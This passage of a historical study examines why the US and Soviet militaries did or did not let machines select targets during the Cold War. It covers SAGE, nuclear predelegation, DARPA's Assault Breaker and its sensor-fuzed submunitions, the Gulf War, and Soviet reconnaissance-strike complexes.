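SAGE is also poor evidence that being outnumbered leads to automation, because the United States had more long-range bombers than the Soviet Union. The historian Paul Edwards, in a lecture that accompanied the film, said the problem was that the best recorded defence against bombers, in the Battle of Britain, had shot down only about 10 percent of them, and in a nuclear war even half a dozen getting through would be a catastrophe. More people did not help. At its peak, a volunteer corps of 305,000 watched the sky from 8,000 posts, but commanders ignored their reports because bombers would have arrived before anyone could check them.

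The 22 centres of the SAGE air defence system cost $8 billion in 1964 dollars, so it was not a cheap substitute for soldiers. Each of its computers needed about a million watts of power. The computer began as a flight simulator project called Whirlwind, which was about to lose most of its Navy funding when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. The Air Force then needed an air defence that it could show the public, and Whirlwind's designers already had plans for military computers.

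During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff barred nuclear air-defence weapons around Florida unless events elsewhere pointed to a wider attack. General John Gerhart, head of the joint American-Canadian air defence command, objected that most batteries of the Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missile had no conventional warheads. The Pentagon's war room found that he was largely right. Each of 34 sites had only two such warheads, although the battalion on its way to Florida carried 72 conventional missiles. The National Security Archive concludes that senior officials had not realized how far the defences depended on nuclear weapons. They could withdraw a commander's permission to use those weapons within hours, but at most other sites he would then have had almost nothing to fire.

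### The Soviet answer

The Soviet Union kept its large army and built nuclear forces. It had tested a bomb four years before NSC 162/2, so the American advantage was a lead in weapons and aircraft, which the Soviets could copy. The National Security Council had foreseen that once both countries had enough weapons and the means to deliver them, neither could prevent retaliation, and the threat of general war would be less useful against smaller attacks.

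A status report for fiscal year 1958, published by the State Department, estimated that the United States would lose its military superiority in the foreseeable future if trends continued. American air defences had improved, but so had the Soviet ability to attack, so it was doubtful whether the United States had gained anything. Long-range missiles made matters worse, because SAGE could direct fighters only against aircraft. In its film, the Air Force had promised protection against the main threat of "today, and quite a few tomorrows", but both countries had intercontinental missiles by the time contractors finished the last SAGE centre in 1963.

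To weaken the First Offset, the Soviet Union needed only enough weapons that could survive an American attack and be used to retaliate, not machines that selected targets. Perimeter, its semi-automatic system for launching a retaliatory strike, came two decades later.

### The retreat from the New Look

General Maxwell Taylor, the U.S. Army's chief of staff, reorganized its divisions to fight on a nuclear battlefield. Officers complained that the doctrine of the new "Pentomic" divisions depended on technology the Army did not yet have, and that each commander had too many subordinate units to control. Human attention was in short supply, as the argument for machine targeting predicts, but the Army had no machine that could have done the commanders' work, and it returned to more conventional divisions in the early 1960s.

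Kennedy replaced massive retaliation with Flexible Response, which added conventional options for meeting smaller attacks. Gentile and colleagues explain the change mainly by the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, which made an American threat to start a nuclear war over limited aggression hard to believe. The United States still had many more nuclear weapons in 1961, but the Soviet Union could do terrible damage in return. European allies also feared that most of the bombs would fall on them. Gentile and colleagues argue that having more options also allowed the United States to take its first steps into the Vietnam War. NATO completed its adoption of a similar strategy in January 1968.

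Kennedy also tightened physical control over the weapons. Permissive action links are locks that prevent a warhead from being armed without a code. National Security Action Memorandum 160, of June 1962, dealt with installing them on nuclear weapons in NATO, and another memorandum in August 1963 concerned the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States. Starting with weapons in Europe fits Eisenhower's earlier worry about bombs scattered across foreign bases better than it fits a response to parity. With these locks, a machine could block a commander's decision to fire, but only if someone higher up kept the code. A commander who had both the code and advance permission could still fire without asking.

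Moral objections explain less of the retreat. Truman had objected to treating the bomb as an ordinary weapon because it killed "women and children and unarmed people", but the strongest objections under Kennedy concerned mistakes. Bundy warned Kennedy in January 1961 that a commander who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy still left Eisenhower's instructions in force, including during the Berlin and Cuban crises, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

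In January 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that predelegation was not in the American interest. He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Three months earlier, the Air Force had test-fired a long-range missile in the middle of the Cuban crisis. But in March 1964 McNamara recommended that President Johnson approve updated predelegation instructions, and Johnson did. Flexible Response had reduced the need to use nuclear weapons early in Europe, but a surprise attack could still kill the president or cut him off from his commanders. Research by Bruce Blair, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, indicates that predelegation lasted at least into the late 1980s.

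## Precision weapons against Soviet tank formations, 1973 to 1991

Flexible Response committed NATO to holding off a Soviet attack with conventional weapons for as long as it could, but by the mid-1970s many planners doubted it could do so for long. The United States tried to strengthen this defense through the Second Offset, which led engineers to design weapons in which a person chose a column of tanks and a sensor picked the tank to hit. They wanted the sensor because the column would be too far away for anyone on the ground to see, and because unguided bomblets usually missed. Few of these weapons reached the troops before the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, apparently not because of moral objections but because of money shortages, technical problems and rivalry between the Army and the Air Force.

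### Tanks that had not yet arrived

The Soviet army planned to attack in waves, or echelons. The first would break into NATO's defences and the others would pour through any gap. According to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, a NATO battalion at the front might face as many as 120 tanks within half an hour. NATO could not easily fall back and regroup because, according to Gentile and colleagues, a defence in depth would almost certainly have destroyed West Germany, the country it was supposed to protect.

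The Arab-Israeli war of 1973 made the U.S. numerical disadvantage against Soviet tank forces look worse. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), a history written for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, reports that the two sides lost more tanks and artillery in 18 days than the U.S. Army had in Europe.

Harold Brown told Congress in 1981 that technology could be a "force multiplier". William Perry, his research chief, had said more concretely in 1978 that American forces should be able to see every high-value target on the battlefield at any time, hit any target they could see and destroy any target they could hit. General William DePuy, who studied the 1973 war for the Army, had written much the same in 1974. Neither Perry's statement nor DePuy's deals with choosing among targets. A force that could destroy everything it saw would hardly need to choose,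 but it would still have to identify targets, for example by distinguishing a tank from a lorry.

The U.S. Army's AirLand Battle doctrine, introduced in 1982, and NATO's plan for follow-on forces attack, adopted in November 1984, both called for striking later waves of Soviet forces on their way to the front. The Office of Technology Assessment's *New Technology for NATO* (1987), a report for Congress, explains that NATO hoped to slow these forces so that its defenders would not face them all at once. Planners measured the distance partly in travel time, with a Soviet unit 72 hours from the battle being roughly 150 kilometres behind its own front line.

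At that range no soldier on the ground could see the tanks. Aircrew could, but few NATO aircraft could attack at night or in bad weather, and Soviet-built air defences had performed well against Israel in 1973. Planners could still send people to find the tanks, or they could build a weapon that found them automatically.

### Why an unguided bomblet was not enough

The existing weapon against a group of vehicles was the cluster bomb, which scatters small unguided bomblets over an area. The *Technology Issues* chapter of *New Technology for NATO* gives the usual density as one bomblet for every 20 square metres. A tank seen from above measures about 15 square metres, but these bomblets could stop it only by striking the thin armour over the engine or turret. That area could be as small as one square metre, so the chance of a bomblet landing on it was about 5 percent. Packing the bomblets more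 densely would help little, because most of the extra ones would fall on the empty ground between tanks.

Engineers could instead put a sensor in each submunition. A sensor-fuzed submunition, such as the Skeet, searches for a vehicle as it falls and fires a metal slug at it from about 100 metres. A terminally guided submunition steers itself into the tank. It searches more ground and carries a more powerful charge than the sensor-fuzed type, but needs costlier electronics. The cost rose quickly, according to the chapter's 1987 prices. Dividing the price of a 1,000-pound load by the price of one submunition gives the number in each load.

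| Type | Cost of one | Number in a 1,000-pound load | Cost of the load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided bomblet | $100 | 200 | $20,000 |
| Sensor-fuzed submunition | $5,000 | 40 | $200,000 |
| Terminally guided submunition | $50,000 | 20 | $1,000,000 |

If four tanks stand 50 metres apart on a road, 200 bomblets at the usual density can just cover them, in a strip 200 metres long and 20 metres wide. Each tank has a 5 percent chance of being stopped, so one load stops 0.2 tanks on average, and stopping one tank takes five loads, which cost $100,000. To match that cost per tank, a load of Skeets must stop two tanks. A load of terminally guided submunitions must stop ten, which is possible only because they can search well beyond the strip.

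The sensor saves more by reducing flights than by reducing munitions. If an aircraft carries one load, stopping a tank with bomblets takes five trips past the Warsaw Pact's air defences. If a load of Skeets stops two tanks, each tank takes a tenth as many trips.

Precision weapons could also leave the choice of target to a person. Since the Vietnam War, American crews had guided weapons by pointing a laser at the target or by steering with a television camera in the weapon's nose. *Technology Issues* puts the cost of such a missile very roughly at $100,000, so destroying a tank would cost about as much as in the examples above if every missile hit. A person watching the picture was also less likely to fall for a decoy. But these missiles had a range of only tens of kilometres, and most of those launched from aircraft required the crew to fly close to the target and stay there until impact.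 The distance to the target and the danger to aircrew therefore favoured machine selection, though the price of the munitions alone did not.

### How Assault Breaker divided the work

DARPA's Assault Breaker programme, which began in 1978, was based on an idea from air defence. In 1975 Leland Strom, a radar expert at the agency, had proposed using a radar that detects moving objects to guide a missile to a group of tanks, much as other radars guided missiles to aircraft. NATO could then attack the tanks before they came into view. Once they did, an American company would be facing a whole battalion, outnumbered at least three to one.

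Army planners were studying neutron bombs for the same purpose. General Donn Starry, who was in charge of the Army's training and doctrine, concluded from those studies that the new weapons were accurate enough to serve that purpose with conventional warheads. Unlike a nuclear warhead, a conventional submunition would have to locate an individual tank.

GAO's *Decisions To Be Made In Charting Future Of DOD's Assault Breaker* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, sets out the planned sequence. In slightly shortened form it ran as follows:

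1. An aircraft circles behind the front, and its radar, called Pave Mover, detects vehicles moving on the enemy's side.
2. A ground station processes the radar data and picks out possible targets.
3. A commander decides which group of vehicles to attack.
4. A crew launches a missile, and the radar follows both the missile and the vehicles.
5. The radar sends the missile an updated position, because the vehicles have moved since launch.
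6. The missile releases its submunitions above the group.
7. Each submunition searches the ground, selects a vehicle and attacks it.

The commander selects the column and authorizes the attack in step 3, but a sensor selects the vehicle to strike in step 7, several minutes later and perhaps 100 kilometres away. The weapon would probably still count as semi-autonomous under current American definitions.

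The commander gave up more than that label suggests, because much of the identification also passed to the sensor. GAO found that the radar under test could not tell armoured vehicles from others, and that an Army and Air Force working group had warned in June 1980 that this could endanger the whole concept. Unless other intelligence showed what was on the road, only the submunition could distinguish a tank from a lorry, and only after its release.

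Van Atta and colleagues describe how it did this. From 800 metres up, an infrared camera could make out details about 1.5 metres across, enough to tell a tank from a lorry but not one kind of tank from another. A small computer looked for the most tank-like patches in the picture and rejected simple decoys such as fires and bales of hay. It then had to choose an aim point before the submunition had fallen 600 metres. Because the submunition could not distinguish kinds of tank, it could not tell friendly tanks from enemy ones, so the commander had to send it where there were no friendly tanks.

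The size of the search area also affected how much of the targeting was left to the machine. Van Atta and colleagues write in one chapter that the submunition in the final tests searched a circle 75 metres across, and in another that terminally guided submunitions glided along a track 500 to 1,000 metres wide and typically several kilometres long. Within a 75-metre circle, the sensor chooses among the one or two vehicles the radar has just located, but over several kilometres it could find a column the commander had never seen.

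If the sensor on a projectile in the later Air Force version of the Skeet detected no target, the projectile exploded after a set time and could still damage equipment and injure people below.

### Fourteen flights and five parked tanks

*Technology Issues* gives the results of 14 flight tests. No single test showed every function working. In three, everything the testers tried worked, and in one of those the submunitions hit several tanks. The testers never tried to hit a moving vehicle, although Assault Breaker was meant for moving columns.

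The best result came in late 1982 at White Sands, a test range in New Mexico, when five terminally guided submunitions hit five parked tanks, one each. A radar on the ground replaced the airborne one. The Skeets scored no hits in the final tests. War on the Rocks instead dates a successful demonstration to late 1981, against tanks 90 miles away, but this is hard to reconcile with the more detailed accounts.

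The tests of smart submunitions took place in clear weather against plain backgrounds, and some used targets that gave off more heat than normal. A real attack in Europe would have been harder, because Soviet vehicles were generally more difficult to detect than American ones and a likely battlefield had more fog, rain and vegetation than an American test range. In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment could not say with confidence whether smart submunitions would ever be at once reliable, resistant to countermeasures and reasonably priced. It considered more realistic testing essential and pointed to Chicken Little, an Army and Air Force programme that was already doing some of it.

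Many possible countermeasures were cheap. Crews could drive further apart, so that fewer vehicles fell within a sensor's search area, or cover their tanks with nets and fresh branches. They could move in bad weather and halt when it cleared. They could also assemble in towns, where buildings and other objects produce so many confusing signals that the chapter describes an attack with these munitions as very difficult. A small camping propane bottle would power an infrared decoy as warm as a tank's engine for several hours.

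Each countermeasure had a drawback. Branches piled on a tank hide it from above but make it easier to see from the ground, which makes them a poor choice near the front. Smoke and clouds of metal strips work only if the crew has warning of the attack. Thicker roof armour would have made existing tanks much too heavy, so the Soviet army would have had to wait for new ones. *Technology Issues* therefore treats how much a countermeasure burdens the enemy as more important than whether one exists. This seems right, since a weapon that forced Soviet columns to spread out and hide would have slowed them even if it hit few tanks.

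A more sensitive sensor would find more camouflaged tanks but also cause more false alarms. Combining infrared with millimetre-wave radar, which works better in bad weather, would reduce mistakes but raise the price and perhaps make the submunition less reliable. The radar was also not ready, and in 1980 DARPA stopped work on a millimetre-wave version after it failed its free-fall tests.

### Recognizing a target without being told where it is

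Assault Breaker's submunitions had a fairly easy task because the radar and the missile had already brought them close to a group of vehicles. Other programmes aimed to build a missile or an aircraft that could pick out a target from a much larger scene. For example, a cruise missile might fly along a road until it found tanks, or a pilot might release a missile and leave at once. This required automatic target recognition, which *Technology Issues* judged more harshly. None of the many laboratory efforts and prototypes had proved reliable enough to justify buying one, and critics thought the obstacles might be insurmountable.

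Part of the difficulty was that a tank looks different from the front, the side and above, and a moving one may be facing any way. The computer had seconds to pick the tank out from a complicated background and distinguish it from a lorry. Engineers also struggled to find enough electrical power and cooling for such a computer on a cruise missile.

LANTIRN, a set of night navigation and targeting pods for fighters, shows that automatic target recognition was still far from replacing a person. Its software was supposed to identify targets, and the pilot would make the final decision to fire. The software had so much trouble that in 1987 the Air Force was considering dropping automatic recognition from the pods. An autonomous missile would have needed more reliable recognition, because no pilot would be there to correct its mistakes.

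Attention was a real constraint with LANTIRN, because the pilot of a single-seat fighter had to fly low, find the targets and fire in a short time. A senior Air Force officer told Congress in the early 1980s that the new equipment would let that pilot make several kills in one pass at night. The case for Assault Breaker's sensors depended much more on distance and poor aim. An outnumbered force had reasons to automate the work in both cases, but the Air Force kept a person in charge with LANTIRN, where the work overloaded its pilots.

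Chips and sensors kept improving, and DARPA continued to fund recognition research. Some of that work later contributed to LOCAAS, a small flying weapon designed to search for targets on its own.

### What became of the parts

The Army and the Air Force never fielded Assault Breaker as a single system. They adopted some parts and dropped or delayed others. The parts that helped a person find targets did better than the parts that chose targets themselves.

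| Weapon or system | What picked the vehicle | Outcome by 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| JSTARS radar aircraft | People, using its picture of moving vehicles | Used in the 1991 Gulf War and later in Bosnia |
| ATACMS missile, first version | Nothing: it scattered unguided bomblets over a place that people had chosen | Used in the 1991 Gulf War |
| Sensor Fuzed Weapon | Infrared sensors in the Skeets | In service only after the Cold War |
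| Brilliant Anti-Tank munition (BAT) | Microphones and an infrared seeker | Delivered in small numbers from 2002; cancelled in 2003 |
| ERAM smart mine | Sensors in the mine | Dropped before full-scale development |

The Pave Mover radar became JSTARS, which the Air Force flew in a converted Boeing 707. It could follow vehicles far beyond the front by day and night, but in 2003 it still could not send updated target positions to a missile in flight. The Army had also left the receiver for these updates out of the first ATACMS because of its cost and technical problems. Analysts had found that omitting it would not be a severe loss, presumably because a fast ballistic missile gives a column little time to move. Without updates, though, the attack depends more on the submunition's own search, since the column may have moved slightly since the commander saw it.

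ATACMS did well because it fitted the launcher of an existing rocket system, so the Army needed no new units to fire it. Its first warhead could destroy missile sites and supply dumps, but not tanks. The Army left an anti-tank version, which would have completed Assault Breaker's original task, for a later model.

That model was to carry 13 BATs. Each was about 90 centimetres long, listened for running tank engines and then homed in on one with an infrared seeker. The acoustic sensor let it search a very large area but could not have detected a column that had stopped and switched off its engines. DARPA's *Brilliant Anti-Tank Munition* puts the number built at more than 1,100, counting pre-production and early production units. The Army had meant to put BAT on a stealthy cruise missile but left that programme in 1993. The resulting move to ATACMS, along with technical problems in several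 components, including the seeker, delayed BAT by at least three years.

The Army cancelled BAT in 2003, but a version called Viper Strike, which crews had begun testing on a drone in 2002, survived. It kept much of the original weapon. BAT had selected its targets automatically, but Viper Strike homed in on the reflection of a laser pointed at the target, so a person again had to choose the vehicle.

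The Air Force continued to develop the Skeet for its Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb that released canisters holding four Skeets each. The weapon entered service almost a decade and a half after the Assault Breaker tests, when the Warsaw Pact no longer existed. The Air Force then found a new use for it on long-range bombers whose role was no longer mainly nuclear. It could help a small bomber force stop a large ground force, but NATO no longer faced a threat like the Soviet tank army, so being outnumbered is a better explanation for why the Air Force started the program than for why it finished it.

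The Extended-Range Anti-armor Mine (ERAM) would have gone furthest in delegating the choice of target. Aircraft would have scattered the mines behind the front, where each would wait beside a road, distinguish tanks from less valuable vehicles and fire a Skeet at a tank. Whoever laid the mines could only have guessed which vehicles would pass and when, whereas someone sending Assault Breaker against a column had seen it on radar. The Air Force completed tests of a prototype but decided, for budgetary reasons, against the full-scale development it had planned for fiscal year 1987.

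DARPA's *Assault Breaker* lists JSTARS, ATACMS and BAT among the systems that were "ultimately fielded with high success". A study by Van Atta and colleagues, which DARPA itself commissioned, concludes that the move from demonstration to a working, integrated system largely failed. Their judgement fits the record better, particularly for BAT, though DARPA's list does show that the programme led to later systems.

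### Money, engineering and service politics

Cost was an obstacle from early on. In 1981 GAO reported a preliminary estimate of $5.3 billion to equip only the part of the front that two American corps would defend. It also noted that nobody had yet properly compared Assault Breaker with other weapons against the same tanks. European governments agreed in principle to follow-on forces attack, but expected their defence budgets to stay flat or shrink. They worried that the plan would make them buy American equipment and take money from the fight at the front.

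Precision weapons faced equally serious competition from the US services' existing plans. The Army was buying tanks and helicopters, and the Air Force wanted F-15 and F-16 fighters. A missile that could destroy tanks at long range might have led Congress to ask whether the Army needed so many tanks, or the Air Force so many aircraft. One DARPA manager recalled a senior Army general saying in 1978 that the Army did not like missiles.

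Assault Breaker also made the Army and the Air Force depend on each other. The Army would fire missiles at targets that an Air Force aircraft had found, but many in the Air Force preferred that their own service attack those targets. From 1983 the Pentagon ran a joint missile programme, but the services wanted different missiles, and the Air Force withdrew its staff in September 1984. Grant (2016), writing in *Air Force Magazine*, gives a more favourable account, in which agreements between the services in the early 1980s produced both ATACMS and JSTARS. Both accounts can be right, because the services cooperated best when one of them could own the system.

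Service politics may have hurt the submunitions most. The Army already had two competing programmes, BAT and an artillery weapon called SADARM, and preferred to continue them rather than adopt DARPA's design. A former director of Assault Breaker believed that DARPA had neglected the submunition to improve the chances of the radar and the missile. If so, the agency neglected the part that chose which tank to hit because it was the hardest to sell to the services.

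Technical problems are harder to separate from politics, because a service that wants a weapon will pay to fix them. General Donald Keith, the Army's head of research, told Congress that engineers still had to make the sensor and warhead small enough to fit in a missile. That took much longer than expected from the demonstration. Engineers also had to shrink SADARM to fit an artillery shell, which made its penetrator less lethal. Its rocket version ended in 1994 for lack of money.

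None of the obstacles described in these histories and audits is a moral or legal objection to letting a sensor choose a tank. *Technology Issues* does raise a concern about giving detection to a sensor "without human intervention", but only that an enemy could fool it. The main opposition parties in West Germany and Britain rejected follow-on forces attack, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment, their deeper disagreements were about NATO's defence policy as a whole and, in Labour's case, about nuclear weapons.

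Engineers and auditors wrote these reports about performance and price, so officers and lawyers would not have recorded moral doubts in them. But the reports do show that cost, engineering problems and rivalry between the services were enough to stop or delay these weapons without such doubts. A decision not to buy a weapon in these years is therefore poor evidence that the Pentagon wanted to keep people in control of targeting.

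### What the Gulf War tested

Some systems descended from Assault Breaker entered combat in January 1991, against Iraq. Two JSTARS aircraft, still in development, flew 49 sorties. During the battle for the Saudi town of Khafji, their crews detected about 80 Iraqi vehicles on their way to join the fighting, and coalition aircraft attacked and stopped them. This was close to what AirLand Battle called for, which was to attack a second force before it could reach the front. But pilots, rather than target-seeking submunitions, attacked the column that the radar had found.

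The Army also fired 32 ATACMS missiles, which struck air-defence sites, supply sites, artillery and rocket positions, and bridges. Most of those targets stay in one place for some time, so people could choose them before launch. The missiles carried no sensors for finding tanks, and neither BAT nor the Sensor Fuzed Weapon was in service yet.

Supporters of the offset saw the 1991 Gulf War as proof of its value. Grant writes that the technology "thoroughly overwhelmed" Iraq's Soviet-built forces, and Admiral Bill Owens, a later vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that it had made victory "inevitable". Even if they are right, the credit belongs mostly to stealth aircraft, radar, satellite navigation and weapons such as laser-guided bombs, with people still choosing the targets. That counts against the idea that an offset needs machines to select targets. The war does not show whether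 machine selection would have worked, because nobody tried it against Iraqi tanks.

The Gulf War is also a poor test of how the Second Offset would have worked against the Soviet army, and not only because Iraq was a weaker opponent. The Second Offset was meant for an attack that might begin with very little warning, in a crowded country with woods, towns and frequent fog. In the Gulf, the coalition had more than five months to bring in forces and supplies, and chose when to begin. It gained control of the air early, so its radar aircraft could watch the battlefield in relative safety. GAO reported in 1981 that the Pentagon expected an enemy to attack the Pave Mover radar and use countermeasures against it because of its key role in the system. Without that radar, NATO's commanders could not have found Soviet columns to target with their missiles.

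## How the Soviet Union responded to precision weapons, 1977 to 1991

Soviet generals wanted computers to speed up their attacks, although their larger army should have given them less reason than NATO to hand targeting to machines. They believed that American missiles would soon be able to hit a tank column within minutes of detecting it. They copied the American idea on paper and in exercises, but they meant commanders to go on choosing the targets, and Soviet industry could not supply enough of the equipment. The army relied mostly on countermeasures such as camouflage, jamming and a larger stock of tanks. Perimeter, the most automated Soviet system of the period, was for nuclear retaliation and was developed for other reasons.

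### What Moscow thought the Americans had

Soviet officers began discussing how electronics would change war in the mid-1970s, before NATO adopted its plans to strike deep behind the front. According to *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, a history of that debate, they thought the American programmes confirmed what they already expected. In 1978 military intelligence warned that NATO might soon achieve a technological surprise, and Soviet journals began to print more articles than ever on American sensors and guided weapons.

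Some of these articles described the weapons as more finished than they were. In November 1985 Major General Vorob'yev wrote in the army newspaper *Red Star* that Assault Breaker needed six to ten minutes to find and destroy a target. *Soviet Responses to FOFA*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1987 report on follow-on forces attack (FOFA), also quotes his estimate that such systems cut the time for an attack by a factor of 10 to 15. The two figures imply that an attack had previously taken between one hour and two and a half. At 20 kilometres an hour, a column covers 20 to 50 kilometres in that time but only two or three in six to ten minutes, so it could no longer escape just by moving on. Yet Assault Breaker's tests had ended about three years before the article, and no Assault Breaker missile had ever been fired at a moving vehicle.

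American specialists later concluded that Soviet analysts had greatly overestimated the U.S. military. But some of this apparent overestimation may have come from discretion about Soviet weapons. Vego (1990), in *Recce-Strike Complexes in Soviet Theory and Practice*, points out that Soviet writers never referred directly to their own reconnaissance-strike systems. An officer who wanted the Soviet army to have such a system could argue for it by describing an American one.

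Soviet planners also tended to assume the worst. General Andrian Danilevich, who led the writing of the General Staff's secret strategy manual, traced this tendency to the German invasion of 1941. He said this in interviews that Hines, Mishulovich and Shull collected in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*.

### Ogarkov's argument

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977, drew the broadest conclusion from the new weapons. In an interview in *Red Star* on 9 May 1984, he said conventional weapons were gaining so much range and accuracy that their effect was approaching that of weapons of mass destruction. This, he said, "inevitably entails a change in the nature of preparing and conducting operations". He also argued that the superpowers had so many nuclear weapons, of so many kinds, that neither could destroy the other's in one strike. *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War* (FitzGerald,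 1986) quotes his view that even a limited number of surviving warheads would do unacceptable damage to the attacker.

Ogarkov was comparing the military results of conventional and nuclear weapons, not their explosive power. If conventional missiles could stop a tank division on the road, a commander would not need to use a nuclear weapon and risk nuclear retaliation. But the missiles needed submunitions that could reliably find a tank, and American engineers had not yet shown they could build them.

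The General Staff also came to expect a longer conventional phase in a European war. Danilevich recalled that planners in 1977 expected this phase to last five or six days, but that by 1981 they thought the whole war might stay conventional. He attributed the change to NATO's growing caution about nuclear weapons in its exercises and to Soviet nuclear strength. Precision weapons were therefore only one reason for the General Staff's new interest in conventional war.

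### The parts of a reconnaissance-strike complex

Assault Breaker was meant to be what the Soviets called a reconnaissance-strike complex, in which sensors, command computers and long-range precision weapons work as one system. Vego, who studied the idea for the U.S. Army, stresses that commanders would assemble the parts for a task rather than keep them together as a permanent unit. One reconnaissance aircraft might serve two complexes at once.

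Soviet manuals listed four parts of the complex. The first was an automated system for reconnaissance and guidance, which drew mainly on aircraft but could also use reports from special forces behind enemy lines. The second was a mobile control centre on the ground, where computers stored and compared the reports. The third was the weapons, and the fourth was a system for fixing the complex's own position precisely, presumably because aiming well at a target's coordinates requires the launcher's own location.

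Soviet writers called the system a reconnaissance-*fire* complex if its weapons were guns and rocket launchers. A division would use one to hit targets up to about 50 kilometres away. Armies and larger formations would add missiles and aircraft to reach about 300 kilometres.

The main purpose of the complex was to save time. Soviet forces had previously reconnoitred a target twice, once to plan the attack and again just before it, and tanks could move away in the meantime. The complex would make the second look unnecessary, but that look had also been the last chance for a person to notice that the tanks had gone or that the vehicles were lorries. According to Vego, a Soviet complex should take no more than six to ten minutes from identifying a target to destroying it. Vorob'yev had credited Assault Breaker with the same time, so the Soviet army may have based its standard on a weapon that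 did not exist.

The Soviet navy had developed something similar earlier, combining submarines, bombers and missile ships for attacks on American aircraft carriers. The Soviet fleet was weaker than the American one, so the navy's early start gives some support to the idea that the weaker side automates first. But the navy pioneered joining sensors to weapons, which does not by itself let a machine choose the target.

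### What the computers were to decide

Soviet writers wanted computers to do the calculations before and after a commander's decision. Vego describes two main kinds of system. The first, for controlling troops, would collect and transmit reports, forecast how a battle might develop and compare the likely results of different plans. The commander would then make the operational decision using the data it had prepared.

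The system for controlling weapons would go further. Of the five targeting steps, its computers would take over much of the detection and guidance and some of the identification. They would also choose which of the available guns, missiles or aircraft to use against each target. Commanders would keep selection and authorization, but with only six to ten minutes for the whole attack, they might have time to do little more than approve the computer's proposals. The SAGE computers may have played a similar decision-support role against bombers.

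Soviet officers worried that this shortage of time would lead to bad decisions. Besides automation, they discussed giving junior officers more freedom. The usual Soviet idea of initiative was choosing the right drill for the situation. In the 1980s military writers also praised *smekalka*, or native wit, which meant doing something unconventional when no drill applied.

This delegation to subordinates partly substituted for delegation to machines, and it went against the army's habits. Vego thought senior commanders' reluctance to delegate might be the most serious weakness of the Soviet command system. That reluctance may also help explain the appeal of computers, because a general who could decide faster with a computer had less need to trust a lieutenant. Soviet theorists did expect the new technology to allow more central control.

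### Countermeasures the army could afford

Danilevich said one Soviet response was to keep more tanks, which required no new electronics. Planners expected modern anti-tank weapons to destroy tanks five to six times as fast as in the Second World War. They estimated losses of about 20,000 tanks in a year of war, while Soviet factories could build only 10,000 to 12,000. The General Staff therefore kept old models in service as a reserve. It had other reasons, including a fear that American factories would outproduce Soviet ones in a long war. But if precision weapons were part of the cause, the offset strategy encouraged the Soviet Union to increase the numerical advantage that the strategy was meant to cancel.

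The army could also put more of its strength into the first wave, leaving less for NATO to attack on the roads behind. It was already giving its forward units newer tanks, artillery and helicopters. Jonathan Alford, a British analyst quoted in *Soviet Responses to FOFA*, argued in 1984 that Moscow had reduced its reliance on follow-on forces just as NATO was being urged to spend heavily on attacking them. Moving whole divisions forward before a war would have had a serious drawback, because NATO would have seen the movement.

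Soviet writers told commanders in the rear to use terrain, field defences and deception as if they were already in combat. Dispersing and camouflaging their forces this way would also have slowed their advance, which was part of NATO's aim.

Jamming cost the attacker less, and the Soviet army combined it with artillery fire against radars and command posts. Vego rated Soviet skill in jamming and deception highly. He expected army headquarters to control the jammers and use them at critical moments in a battle.

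A bolder response was to change the plan of attack. An operational manoeuvre group, made up of one or more reinforced armoured divisions, would break into NATO's rear early in the war to look for precision weapons, command posts and nuclear launchers. Its tanks would then no longer be waiting on the roads where NATO planned to strike. The idea came from the mobile groups of the Second World War, and troops first practised it in the Zapad-81 exercise.

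Soviet writers also called for pre-emptive strikes on NATO's sensors and launchers. The army planned to carry these out by linking its existing reconnaissance units to centres that assessed targets and kept a group of weapons on call. In Zapad-83, troops practised defending against precision weapons, attacking the enemy's complexes and commanding their own. The emphasis on striking first made a crisis more dangerous, since a radar aircraft so valuable to NATO was an obvious first target.

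| Response | How far it had gone by the late 1980s |
|---|---|
| More tanks in service | In place |
| Stronger first wave | Under way, partly for other reasons |
| Dispersal and camouflage | Established in doctrine |
| Jamming | Equipment in service |
| Operational manoeuvre groups | In exercises from 1981 |
| Pre-emptive strikes on sensors and launchers | In exercises, mainly with existing weapons |
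| Reconnaissance-strike complexes | In exercises from 1983, with only part of the equipment |

None of these responses required a machine to select a target. In 1990, Vego still expected Soviet rocket launchers and short-range missiles to get terminally guided munitions only in the future.

### The campaign against the NATO plan

The Soviet government also tried to stop NATO from buying the weapons. Its press described follow-on forces attack as an American plan for a surprise offensive and told Europeans they would pay an extra $30 billion, much of it to American companies. Andrei Kokoshin, a researcher at a Moscow institute, warned that the plan could ruin talks on reducing forces in central Europe. NATO adopted the plan despite the campaign. European governments already had doubts about the cost, so it is hard to tell whether the campaign changed anyone's mind.

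A more substantial argument came from the commentator Nikolai Portugalov, who wrote in *Moscow News* in December 1984 that nobody could tell a cruise missile with a conventional warhead from one with a nuclear warhead. He claimed that the side under attack would have to answer with nuclear weapons and would need to prepare for an automatic response "well in advance". He meant this as a threat to foreign readers, but the ambiguity he described was real.

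### Why the Soviet Union could not build its own version

The electronics were a major obstacle. The first Soviet computers for military command, in the mid-1970s, were too large and heavy for use at the front. The Ryad series, which reached division headquarters by the end of the decade, copied IBM designs. According to Vego, Soviet manufacturers guaranteed their minicomputers for only 200 hours without an error, when the world standard was 20,000 to 40,000. If the machines typically ran that long between errors, a system that depended on ten of them would have had a fault about every 20 hours.

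The army also had few of the computer links that turn separate sensors and weapons into a complex. Vego estimated that Soviet computing was about five years behind Western standards, and further behind in artificial intelligence, which he thought would matter most for analysing reports automatically. In Afghanistan, Soviet forces connected reconnaissance, command and fire only in marginal, local operations. But that war was a poor test, because the theorists had designed the system to fight large armies, not guerrillas.

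Money was short too, and much of it went on older kinds of weapon. Danilevich said the army was at one point buying six types of tank, because a new model appeared before the factories had finished supplying the last. Ogarkov wanted to reform the forces around the new technology but fell out with the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, over procurement and much else. He lost his post in September 1984. In a mid-1980s publication, he admitted that there were not yet enough of the new weapons to change how the army fought.

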